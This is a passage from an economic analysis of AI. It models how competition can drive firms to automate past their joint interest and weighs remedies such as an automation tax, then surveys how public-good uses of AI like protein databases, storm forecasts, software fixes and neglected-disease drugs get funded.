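Competition among the firms that adopt AI could also cause harm, even if developers built all the right tools. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves the wage, but the worker used to spend that wage on things that other firms sell. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that firms can therefore automate so much that their own profits fall, even when all of them foresee it. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, connects this to Marx's idea that competition forces each business to do what it must to survive, although the result damages all of them.

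### Ten firms that share their customers

In the model, each of N identical firms in one industry chooses α, the share of its tasks to automate with AI. The saving per task, s, is the wage, w, minus the cost of the AI. The lost demand, ℓ, is the value of the sales the industry loses when one worker loses a job. It equals λ(1 − η)w, where λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products and η is the share of lost pay that they recover through new jobs or benefits. The friction, k, is how quickly tasks get harder to automate as a firm automates more of them.

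Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI does the same task for $40, so the saving s is $60, or 0.6 of a wage. If workers spend 80% of their income on the industry's products and recover half of their lost pay, each displaced worker costs the industry 0.8 × 0.5 × $100 = $40 in sales, so ℓ is 0.4. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. With k = 1, fitting AI into the work costs almost nothing for the first task, $20 for the task a fifth of the way through, and $100 for the last.

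When one of ten firms replaces a worker, only a tenth of the lost $40 comes out of its own sales. It keeps automating until the cost of fitting in the next task uses up the remaining $56:

s − ℓ/N − kα = 0, so α = (s − ℓ/N)/k = (0.6 − 0.04)/1 = 56%

If the ten firms decided together, they would count the whole $40:

α = (s − ℓ)/k = (0.6 − 0.4)/1 = 20%

The first formula doesn't include rivals' choices. When rivals automate, a firm loses the same amount of sales whatever it does itself, so 56% remains its best choice.

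| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Daily profit per job, compared with no automation | Tax per task that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | +$2.00 | none |
| 2 | 40% | $0 | $20 |
| 10 | 56% | −$4.48 | $36 |
| Very many | 60% | −$6.00 | $40 |

When two firms compete, competition eliminates the entire gain from automating, and when ten compete, all end up worse off than if none had automated. A monopolist automates least because it bears the full loss of sales that its automation causes.

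Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or $36 with ten firms. Each firm then automates 0.6 − 0.36 − 0.04 = 20% of its tasks. Firms gain $2 per job before tax but pay $7.20 in tax, so they lose $5.20, compared with $4.48 without the tax. They therefore benefit only if they get some of the money back. Returning $0.72 per job would leave them no worse off than without the tax, and the government could give the other $6.48 to displaced workers.

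Better AI can make excess automation worse. If it also raises output, each firm hopes to take sales from its rivals, but all of them expand and the gains cancel out. However, the problem disappears if AI becomes easy enough to install. With k at 0.2, automating everything would also maximise joint profit, so there would be no excess automation for the tax to correct, though the question of who gets the income would remain.

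### Why other remedies leave the choice unchanged

A basic income does not change a firm's incentive to automate. Because everyone receives it, employed or not, it raises the firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm replaces its next worker. The firm still weighs a $60 saving against $4 in lost sales and the cost of installation. A tax on profits does not change the incentive either. A 25% tax reduces both the saving and the costs by a quarter, so any task that was worth automating before the tax still is.

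Voluntary agreements to limit automation break down because each firm can profit by breaking them. If all ten firms agreed to 20% automation, a firm that went back to 56% would gain $6.48 per job and cost the other nine a combined $12.96. Firms can't easily see how much their rivals have automated, and by the time they find out, the automation is hard to reverse. If only nine firms joined, they would settle on 24% while the tenth stayed at 56%.

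Sharing profits with workers helps a little, since workers spend some of the money in the industry. But even if firms handed over all their profits, automation would fall only from 56% to 46%, and no firm would do this voluntarily. Retraining works better because it directly restores lost demand. If displaced workers recovered all their pay, firms would no longer automate too much, and if those workers moved into better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little.

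Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, objects in Forward Future that the model's result about basic income follows from how the model defines the payment. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat it as a constant, so it cannot affect anyone's decisions. Santens argues that a guaranteed income would let people retrain or wait for a better job, which would raise η and shrink the problem. He is right about the definition, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn against reading the result as a verdict on every kind of basic income. It is less clear whether the payments would raise η. Santens cites a study that found Alaska's annual dividend had no effect on overall employment and slightly increased part-time work, but that dividend is far too small to live on while retraining.

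Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also claim too much when they write that only an automation tax can correct the incentive, because a subsidy would also correct it in their own model. If the government paid firms $36 for each task that a person still did, the saving from automation would fall from $60 to $24, and each firm would again stop at 20%. The subsidy would cost the government $28.80 per job, while the tax would raise $7.20. However, officials would only have to count employees to pay the subsidy, whereas the tax requires them to decide which software has replaced someone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas hope that payroll records and purchasing audits would make that possible. They also acknowledge that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

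### Whether the spending really disappears

In the basic version of the model, firms produce exactly as much after automating as before, so the lost demand lowers only prices. Suppose workers spend $80 a day on each task's output and outside customers spend $40, for a total of $120. When firms automate 56% of tasks, total spending on each task's output falls to $97.60 and the price falls by 19%. Workers who keep their jobs can then buy 23% more of the industry's products with the same wage, and outside customers get 41% of the output instead of a third.

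So part of what firms and displaced workers lose goes to other people as cheaper goods. Workers as a group still lose. Their total pay falls by 28%, but the amount of the industry's output it can buy falls by only about 11.5%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas concede that their measure of welfare, which counts money rather than goods, understates the benefits when AI raises output. This weakness also affects their main result.

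Owners might also spend their higher incomes. If they spent half of their profits on the industry's products, each firm would automate 53% of its tasks instead of 56%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the real share to be low because rich people tend to save extra income or buy luxuries, and a maker of cheap furniture can't quickly switch to making yachts. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) simulates an economy in which consumption and the capital stock fall when automation mainly reduces low-skilled workers' incomes, but rise when it brings large productivity gains. Spending from other sources makes up most of the loss, but less of it when a few people own most of the shares.

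Money that owners save also supports demand. Savers lend or invest it, and when more people want to save, interest rates fall until someone else borrows and spends the money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this objection in the June version of their paper. If interest rates adjust freely and everyone can borrow, they write, the lost demand moves elsewhere in the economy and doesn't justify a tax. They see a case for a tax when rates are already near zero, or when displaced workers cannot borrow against their future earnings. This is a considerable retreat from their position in March, when they presented the problem as one that persists even with complete credit markets.

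Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model the whole economy and find that AI can cause either a slump or a boom. Firms' sales, investment and employment fall if the central bank does nothing. If it cuts interest rates enough to keep everyone employed, investment rises first and workers' consumption follows. In the model, workers' share of income equals the share of tasks that people do. If machines go from doing 35% of tasks to 45%, workers' share falls from 65% to 55%, and their total income rises only if output grows by more than 18%.

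Keeping everyone employed gets harder in two ways. At first, real wages have to fall, and since employers rarely cut pay in money terms, this happens through inflation. Later, weak spending by workers may push the interest rate needed for full employment below zero, lower than the central bank can set it. Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which reduce firms' costs and support workers' incomes. They don't consider a slump the most likely outcome.

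Output falls only under more extreme assumptions. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* gives an example in which workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents. Workers receive 60% of income, so on average people spend 62 cents of each extra dollar. They also spend 38 regardless of their income, so output is 38/(1 − 0.62) = 100. AI then cuts workers' share to 5%, which lowers average spending to 23.5 cents of each extra dollar. Cheaper goods raise the fixed part of spending only to 40, so output falls to 40/(1 − 0.235) = 52.

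That result assumes that people soon have enough of everything and that nobody invests what owners save. If cheaper goods raised the fixed part of spending to 80, output could not fall below 100, no matter how little workers earned. Imas thinks a real contraction is unlikely because automation would be gradual, people keep finding new things to want, and governments would step in, but he expects weak demand to slow growth.

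New industries could also take on the displaced workers. Building data centres and power supplies for AI already creates skilled jobs, some of which may pay more than the jobs AI removes. But in the past, workers who lost their jobs in large layoffs usually earned less for many years. Finding work could also get harder as more firms automate, because the job market gets crowded or people's skills decay. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) shows that either cause leads to the same automation tax when all firms are alike. When some firms automate much more than others, skill decay produces a larger total loss than crowding.

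The tax is risky if the lost demand is much smaller than $40. If all the spending came back, automating 60% of tasks would be best, but a $36 tax would hold firms at 24%. That would cost $6.48 per job, the same amount the tax gains when the original assumptions are right. A $36 tax does more good than harm only if the true loss is above $20, so starting with a small tax would be safer.

### Other reasons to automate too much

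Several other theories predict excessive automation for reasons other than lost customers. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that firms have a particular incentive to automate jobs that pay workers more than they could earn in other work. As in the earlier example of the $92 machine, a firm can profit by avoiding a high wage even when the economy as a whole loses.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also warn about "so-so" automation, which replaces workers but barely raises productivity. If a machine costs $98 a day and a worker costs $100, the $2 saving does little to lower prices or create jobs elsewhere, but the worker still loses the whole wage. The layoff trap cannot explain this case, because with ten firms, each would lose $4 of its own sales to save $2, so none would automate. The trap is most dangerous when AI is much cheaper than people.

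Firms can also automate too much because they value future income more than displaced workers do. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2023) studies workers who take a long time to find new jobs and can't borrow much in the meantime. Suppose automation costs workers $30 now and brings them $40 in ten years. At 2% interest, the later $40 is worth about $33 today, so the project looks worthwhile. But a worker struggling to pay the rent may value it at no more than $20 today. Firms decide by the market interest rate, so they automate too much or too soon. This can happen even with a single firm. Giving displaced workers loans or income support would address the cause more directly than taxing machines.

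Taxes may also encourage firms to automate too much. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue that the United States taxes labour too heavily compared with capital. For example, a worker might cost a firm $100, including $25 in tax, while a machine costs $90, including $5 in tax. The firm chooses the machine, even though the worker is cheaper before tax, at $75 compared with $85. If the government set both taxes correctly, this reason for a separate automation tax would disappear.

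Automation may also create a political risk that no single firm takes into account. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models an economy in which each firm's automation raises owners' share of income, and greater inequality makes a revolt more likely. A government that served only the owners might therefore limit automation to protect them. It could also give workers more money or suppress protest, and either would allow firms to automate further. In the model, such a government usually ends up choosing repression, unless the threat of revolt is weak or there is little capital. The result depends on a simplified account of politics, but it shows that owners can want less automation collectively than they choose individually.

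### Jobs that nobody filled

Some firms have cut many jobs and cited AI as the reason. In February 2026 the payments company Block laid off nearly half of its 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. Such explanations are weak evidence that AI caused the cuts, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to overhiring.

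The wider job figures point to weak hiring more than to mass dismissals. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covered in Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* in November 2026, found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to people firms never hired and names AI as a possible cause.

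AI probably did not start this decline. April 2023 was only five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms could have automated much office work. Higher interest rates and the hiring boom that followed the pandemic are more plausible early causes, though AI may explain more of the gap since then. The size of the gap depends on whether the old trend would have continued.

AI may affect young workers most. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, as an early sign that entry-level jobs are being hit hardest. This is consistent with reduced hiring, since a firm can shrink its junior staff by not replacing people who leave. In the layoff model, an unfilled job has the same effect as a dismissal because the firm no longer pays the wage. But junior staff earn less, so each missing job removes less spending.

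Even if AI had caused the whole white-collar gap, the lost demand would be small. At $80,000 a year, 1.5 million jobs would pay $120 billion. If workers recovered half of that income and would have spent 80% of the other half, consumer spending would fall by $48 billion, or about 0.2% of the more than $20 trillion that American consumers spend each year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas agree that displacement is not yet large enough for the effect they describe to be visible, and they present it as a weakness in the economy rather than a current crisis. David George of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz goes much further, calling the AI job apocalypse a "complete fantasy", according to Fortune (2026). However, his firm invests in AI companies, and today's low figures do not show what would happen if AI took over office work much faster.

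Higher AI costs could slow automation and still leave firms automating too much. If the AI in the example cost $60 per task instead of $40, the saving would fall to $40 and each of the ten firms would cut back to automating 36% of its tasks. But $40 in lost sales would cancel out that saving, so the firms would do best jointly by automating nothing. The gap between what they choose and what is best for them jointly would still be 36 percentage points.

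Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs. This would not be conclusive, because ordinary price competition can also wipe out the profit from a new technology. A better test of the lost demand would compare shops in towns where many office workers had lost their jobs with similar shops elsewhere. Testing the role of competition would require comparing industries that can save the same amount with AI but have different numbers of firms. The model predicts more automation where there are many small rivals. So far, large firms use AI more in the Census survey, but they can also spread the cost of installing it over more work, so the survey can't settle whether competition increases automation.

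## Who builds and pays for AI uses that benefit everyone

Competition may lead firms to automate too much, but it also leaves some valuable uses of AI with hardly anyone to build them. A cure for a disease that affects poor farmers, a storm forecast that anyone can read, and a repair to free software can be worth far more than they cost, yet bring in little or no revenue. AI makes them cheaper to develop, but someone still has to pay the remaining development costs and the cost of getting the results to the people they would help.

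### Why a low cost is not enough

The most obvious obstacle is that many users have no money. The most common form of sleeping sickness had about 600 reported cases in 2024, according to *Innovation is Hope* (2026), the annual report of DNDi, a non-profit that develops drugs for neglected diseases. Even if every patient could pay $1,000 for a cure, sales would be about $600,000 a year, which is too little for any company to run a clinical trial.

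Copying can leave the producers of information underpaid even when its users are rich. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, explain that competition pushes the price of information towards the cost of copying it, which is close to zero. Its producers have therefore relied on patents, secrecy, public money or market power. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to widen the gap between what information is worth and what its producers earn, because AI helps everyone extract value from what others publish.

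Other benefits come from preventing harm. If a hospital repairs its software before an attack, nobody can identify the patients who would have suffered, so such repairs are easy to cut from a budget.

Esposito and Zhang (2026) use a simple model of this kind of underinvestment in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A private producer spends until the last dollar brings in a dollar of revenue, but the best amount for society is reached when the last dollar creates a dollar of total value, whoever receives it. Suppose that spending $x million on a project creates $20√x million of value. The best amount to spend is then $100 million, which creates $200 million of value. A producer that captures a tenth of the value receives $2√x million in revenue, so it stops at $1 million, or 1% of the best amount.

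Esposito and Zhang apply the model to the tests developers use to compare their systems. A test question is informative only while the best models sometimes get it wrong, and it stops being useful sooner if it leaks into training data. Replacing it takes experts who are scarce and get more expensive as models improve. As suggested earlier, a public test of how well AI helps nurses might steer developers cheaply, but somebody would have to keep paying for new questions.

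When research gets cheaper, the subsidy such projects need falls by a larger percentage than their cost. If a drug costs $100 million to develop and would earn $20 million, a donor has to add $80 million. If AI halves the development cost, the donor needs to add only $30 million, 63% less. But if $70 million of the original cost was for trials, and AI makes only the other $30 million of work ten times cheaper, the drug still costs $73 million and needs a subsidy of $53 million.

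### Protein structures

Taxpayers paid for much of the groundwork for AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, and Google paid for the model itself. The second version was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that researchers had been filling with laboratory results since 1971, and performed well in CASP, an open competition. Since 2021, DeepMind and a publicly funded European institute have offered the predictions in a free database, which now covers more than 200 million proteins and is also open to companies.

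Researchers on neglected diseases have benefited from AlphaFold without having to pay for it. Ros-Lucas, Martínez-Peinado and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating molecular similarity and alphafold-based structural alignment for target discovery*, used AlphaFold structures to work out which proteins a compound might act on in the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Their method found the right protein in six of the eight known cases they checked.

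Access has narrowed as the tools have become more useful for designing drugs. DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 to academics in 2024 but barred commercial use. In February 2026 its sister company Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced IsoDDE, a stronger system that helps design medicines as well as predict structures. The company published 27 pages of results but almost nothing about how the system works, according to Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. Isomorphic has drug-development deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis.

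How much secrecy hurts outside researchers depends on how soon they can catch up. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop the open model Boltz-2, told Scientific American that he doubts private data was essential to the results of Isomorphic's IsoDDE, and his team is still finding improvements using public data. If he is right, secrecy only delays other researchers, but if he is wrong, open teams will need new public data before they can match IsoDDE. A researcher at the drug company Takeda pointed out that nobody outside Isomorphic knows how much its data contributed.

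Secrecy can also help attract money for drug development. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May, according to AAP's *Isomorphic Labs secures $2.1 Billion funding*, and investors would have been very unlikely to put in that much if every rival could download the system. Some of the money may produce drugs that an open project could never have afforded to test.

### Hurricane forecasts

DeepMind's hurricane model also depends on public data. Governments run the satellites, aircraft and weather stations that collected its training data, and Google paid for the training. DeepMind posts the model's forecasts on a public website, and the US National Hurricane Center uses them in preparing its free warnings.

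AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. A coastal city that needs 60 hours to evacuate can now decide with roughly the accuracy it used to have 36 hours before landfall, when it was too late. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry found that through September 6 the model had also predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% five days ahead.

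Weather forecasting is probably the easiest of the four cases. The model is cheap to run once trained, and an official service already existed to check its forecasts and pass them on. Google can also sell forecasts to businesses through its cloud service, which gives it some commercial reason to fund the research. But better forecasts don't provide transport or shelter, and many poor countries have weaker warning systems. Google could also stop publishing, and the model would get worse if governments stopped paying for observations.

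### Software flaws

AI companies have paid for most of the recent search for flaws in widely used software. When Anthropic launched its Glasswing programme in April 2026, it offered up to $100 million in credits for its models and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Everyone who uses the software benefits when a flaw is fixed, whether or not they have paid for the software.

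AI is finding software flaws far faster than they are being fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. That is a repair rate of about 4%, although some reports were recent and some fixes may be missing from the list.

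Many maintainers are volunteers. Suppose a group of them receives 100 valid reports a week and can fix 40. After a year, the backlog is 3,120 reports. If a better AI sends them 200 reports a week, they still fix only 40, and the backlog after a year is 8,320. It could be larger, because reading the extra reports leaves less time for fixing them. Even after a repair is released, many users install it late or never.

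Sorting the reports could help more than finding new flaws. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, according to VulnCheck figures in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). At that rate, the backlog of 3,120 contains about 44 flaws that attackers will exploit, and the volunteers could fix those in little more than a week if they knew which ones to fix. The share of flaws exploited may rise as attackers get better AI.

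A large company can assign staff to fix security flaws. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (October 2026). But Microsoft has paying customers, and a volunteer who maintains a free software library usually doesn't.

### Medicines for diseases of poor countries

Several projects now use AI to look for these medicines. ASAP-0017445, an antiviral that works in the laboratory against the viruses that cause COVID and MERS, is the furthest along of those in DNDi's portfolio. It grew out of the COVID Moonshot, in which volunteer chemists submitted more than 18,000 molecule designs and the organisers published every result without patents. In 2025 DNDi and its partners chose it as a candidate to move towards a first trial in people.

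Complete openness almost stopped the Moonshot. Nobody owned its compounds, so no manufacturer or funder wanted to invest in them, for fear that a competitor would patent a slightly altered version and take control. The partners then patented the compound themselves, claiming only enough to keep others from monopolising it, and they offer licences to any number of manufacturers. The patent protects investors from a rival's monopoly, but it creates no monopoly profit to pay for trials, so donors still have to fund them.

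Anthropic has started its own programmes for diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that the company will do only the work that comes before trials in people. In May Anthropic and the Gates Foundation also committed $200 million over four years to health, education and economic mobility, which Anthropic described as areas "where markets alone will not" spread the benefits of AI. One project will screen possible polio vaccines by computer. Others will look for treatments for HPV, a virus that causes cervical cancer, and for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder.

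Drugs often stall after the compound has been found. A company discovered fexinidazole in 1978, but it sat in a collection that later passed to Sanofi. The non-profit DNDi began searching that collection in 2005 and recognised fexinidazole as a treatment for sleeping sickness. Swissinfo's *Swiss non-profit drugmakers team up as funding shrinks* explains that such non-profits usually work with existing molecules that manufacturers dropped because they saw no money in them. If an AI found a hundred more such molecules, manufacturers would drop most of them for the same reason.

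The Decoder reports that Vas Narasimhan, the head of Novartis, thinks AI could cut drug development from about 12 years to seven or eight and double the success rate from 8% to 16%. But he expects tests in animals and people to take about as long as they do now.

Funding for research into neglected diseases is shrinking. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) put worldwide spending at $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak. Spending fell by almost another $97 million in 2024, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*. Tuberculosis research received $806 million in 2023, though governments had agreed to a target of $5 billion a year.

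TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) cites an estimate by Impact Global Health that such research returns more than 400 times its cost. TB Alliance develops tuberculosis drugs and depends on this funding, so it has an interest in a high estimate. But even if the estimate were 40 times too high, the research would still return more than ten times its cost.

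Delivery is underfunded too. Funding for neglected tropical diseases is 30% below its pre-COVID level, and sudden cuts have left donated medicines at risk of expiring before anyone takes them, according to allAfrica's *Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases Requires Sustained Action*. Bill Gates considers AI even more important for delivering care than for discovering drugs. His foundation and OpenAI are spending $50 million to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics within two years, starting in Rwanda, according to Observer's *Bill Gates and OpenAI Join Forces to Launch A.I. Health Program* (2026). That works out to $50,000 per clinic for AI that may save nurses a lot of time, but it won't pay for the medicines they prescribe.

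### Paying for results

Donors usually pay researchers in advance, whether or not the work succeeds. With pull funding, they instead promise to pay for a result once it exists. If each attempt at a drug costs $40 million and 8% of attempts succeed, the promise has to be worth at least $500 million to attract a company that cares only about its average return. At Narasimhan's 16% success rate, $250 million would be enough. By raising the success rate, better AI therefore lets donors pay for more drugs with the same money.

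The best-known example is the advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, which protect children against a major cause of pneumonia. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion. Participating companies had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and received a $3.50 bonus on the early doses. GSK and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year. This was 15% of the annual target of 200 million, so each qualified for 15% of the fund, or $225 million. That paid for the bonus on about 64 million of the 300 million doses each company promised.

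*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the programme helped to immunise more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. It also found that poor countries caught up with the rest of the world faster on this vaccine than on the rotavirus vaccine, which came out at about the same time without such a commitment. This comparison covers only two vaccines, and Michael Kremer helped to develop the idea of these commitments.

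Critics, including Médecins Sans Frontières, dispute how much of this the bonus achieved. Wyeth, which Pfizer bought in 2009, had sold an earlier version of Pfizer's vaccine in the United States since 2000, and Wyeth and GSK were already developing newer ones for rich countries. The critics argue that donors overpaid two large companies for products that would have existed anyway. A cheaper Indian vaccine, at about $2 a dose, qualified only around 2020. The number of lives saved is an estimate of the vaccine's effect, and nobody knows how many children would have received the vaccine without the commitment. The stronger argument for the programme is that it got companies to build factories for poor countries sooner. This is little evidence of whether such a promise can bring about an invention that is still far off, such as a new tuberculosis vaccine.

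Pull funding suits AI uses with results that someone can check. The US defence research agency DARPA used it in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025 and rewarded teams for finding and repairing software flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them, a far higher share than Glasswing's, although volunteers did not have to review these repairs. Hurricane forecasts are just as easy to score because the storm arrives within days. Outbreak warnings are harder to score because serious outbreaks are rare, and a system that raises an alarm every week will eventually be right by chance.

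A promise of future money also doesn't help an organisation that can't pay for the work up front. DNDi has no laboratory of its own and depends on grants. Unlike a pharmaceutical company, it couldn't fund ten years of trials in the hope of a prize.

### Public computing and state science programmes

Governments can also supply the equipment. In 2024 the United States began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers outside the big companies access to computing, data and models. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on the full version over six years. In November 2025 President Trump ordered a larger effort, the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI for research. The stated aim is to double the productivity of American science within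 a decade. The order included no new money, but the department announced about $320 million in initial funding that December.

Public computers are most useful for valuable problems that need more computing power and whose solutions are hard to charge for. A materials scientist with a good idea may need only a few weeks on a large machine. But the order also calls for rules on who owns the results and who may commercialise them, and AI companies are partners in the mission. Depending on those rules, public money could support another closed system like IsoDDE or another open resource like the AlphaFold database. Requiring users to publish their models and data in return for computing time would keep the results open, but it would deter some companies.

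Computing doesn't help much where data are missing. In September, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in OpenAI Foundation grants for open biological data. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that many advances in medicine will need new observations, and that no single institution has enough reason to pay for some of the most useful datasets.

One grant will fund measurements of how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, and open competitions to predict this, like those CASP ran for protein structure. Problems with absorption and distribution are a common reason drugs fail. Another grant will fund an attempt to buy the regulatory files of failed drugs and publish them. A company has little to gain by releasing such a file, but reading it might save years for the next team to try the same approach.

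Software needs upkeep too. The Open Source for Science Fund's *Meet Our Inaugural Cohort* (2026) announced $10.1 million over two years for 18 widely used biology programs. That averages about $280,000 a year per program, roughly the cost of one or two engineers.

### What donors gave in 2026

The OpenAI Foundation could become by far the largest of these donors. It controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it, a stake worth around $130 billion according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). It has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that it gave no time frame. In March it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in those two areas, jobs and community programmes.

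| Money | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, main pledge | $25 billion | No time frame |
| OpenAI Foundation, first year | At least $1 billion | Planned from March 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation, health data | Over $125 million | Grants announced in September |
| OpenAI Foundation, American non-profits | $50 million | Grants announced in October |
| Anthropic and the Gates Foundation | $200 million | Grants, credits and support over four years |
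| DNDi, all its work | €52.9 million | Spent in 2025 |
| Isomorphic Labs | $2.1 billion | One funding round |
| AI drug discovery, all companies | $46 billion | Investment and licensing deals, first half of 2026 |

According to OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026), the $50 million went to 163 organisations that help people find services, make art or report local news, and they may use any company's AI or none. Adding the funding for health data brings the total to $175 million. The foundation has also launched a programme on Alzheimer's disease, so its full total is higher, but it is still far short of its target of $1 billion by March.

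Even so, the foundation's giving has grown enormously from the $7.6 million it granted in 2024. But a billion dollars is less than 1% of its $130 billion stake in OpenAI. American law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. For a stake of that size, 5% would be $6.5 billion, more than the world spends on research into neglected diseases. Because the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, it would have to sell some of them to give that much, and their value depends on OpenAI's commercial success.

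The commercial total in the last row, from PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion*, overstates what companies have paid. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, found that several of the largest partnerships of 2025 paid only 2% of their announced value up front, with the rest depending on the success of drugs, most of which fail. If every deal in the $46 billion total followed that pattern, companies would have paid $920 million up front. Even that would be about seven times the foundation's grants for health data, and Isomorphic's funding round alone raised more than twice the $920 million. Spending on AI in general is far larger. At the start of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $650 billion during the year, mostly in data centres.

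Gifts of credits also cost the giver less than their stated value. In June Anthropic offered up to 50 research projects as much as $30,000 each in credits, or $1.5 million at most (*Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available*, 2026). In July it offered up to $50,000 per project for work on rare genetic diseases (Anthropic, 2026). If computing makes up half of the price, a $30,000 credit costs Anthropic $15,000. The credit still helps a laboratory that would have bought the same thing, but a laboratory that lacks a technician can't use it to pay one.

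### Whether companies would do it anyway

Companies produced some of the best examples of AI that benefits everyone without anyone paying them to. Google gave away AlphaFold's predictions and publishes its hurricane forecasts. A company may do this for its reputation, or because scientists like to work where they can publish something important. But this prestige doesn't oblige scientists to stay. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, has since left Google DeepMind for Anthropic.

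Public goods can also be a by-product of paid work. The Decoder reports that Anthropic says developing drugs itself will help it build better tools for the whole industry. If so, its programmes for neglected diseases partly pay for themselves, because a model that learns to design drugs for poor patients can use the same skills on drugs for richer ones. This applies to the early stages of drug development, which resemble the work customers pay for, but it gives Anthropic no reason to fund a trial in rural Congo, because its models would learn little from it.

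The pharmaceutical industry provides a much longer record of whether concern for reputation leads companies to do such work. Drug companies lent their expertise and compound collections to non-profits partly to look responsible, and some investors watch how they rank on an index of how well they serve poor countries. But the companies' research spending on neglected diseases fell from $824 million in 2018 to $623 million in 2024, and the non-profit DNDi went from 15 pharmaceutical partners in 2015 to five, according to Swissinfo. Laurent Fraisse, who runs research at DNDi, says the index gives companies too much credit for donating existing drugs and too little for the more expensive search for new ones. The foundation behind the index replies that it also scores research and that donations don't make up for a lack of research.

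AI companies may be more generous, since some of them committed to benefiting everyone when they were founded, and a non-profit is a major owner of OpenAI. But the industry is young and growing fast, and drug companies were also more willing to help before they began to cut unprofitable research. Companies also gain much more reputation from launching a project than from maintaining it in its tenth year. A donor that wants the hurricane forecasts or the protein database to last could sign a contract with the company that runs them. The contract could set a fixed term, require a public copy of the model, and provide money for someone else to take over if the company leaves.

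## How the gains are divided

Users have received most of the value of past inventions, mainly through lower prices. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in American business kept only about 2.2% of the value they created between 1948 and 2001. But people still did most of the work in those decades, so ordinary households also received much of the gain through rising wages. AI could still give users most of its value through lower prices without raising wages as earlier inventions did.

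### How much innovators keep

Nordhaus compared profit margins with productivity growth. If innovators kept a large share of the value, margins should have risen sharply whenever productivity grew quickly, but they rose only slightly. He concluded that innovators keep around 7% of the savings in the first year. Rivals then copy them, which erodes that share by about 20% a year. In simplified form:

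share kept = α × (r − g)/(r − g + λ)

α is the first-year share and λ is the rate of erosion. r is the rate at which investors discount future profits, and g is the growth rate of the economy. With Nordhaus's values of 7%, 20%, 10% and 3%, the result is 1.8%, close to his own 2.2%. His estimates range from 1.3% to 3.3%. He had to take the erosion rate from other research, mainly on patents, because his data could not reveal both α and λ.

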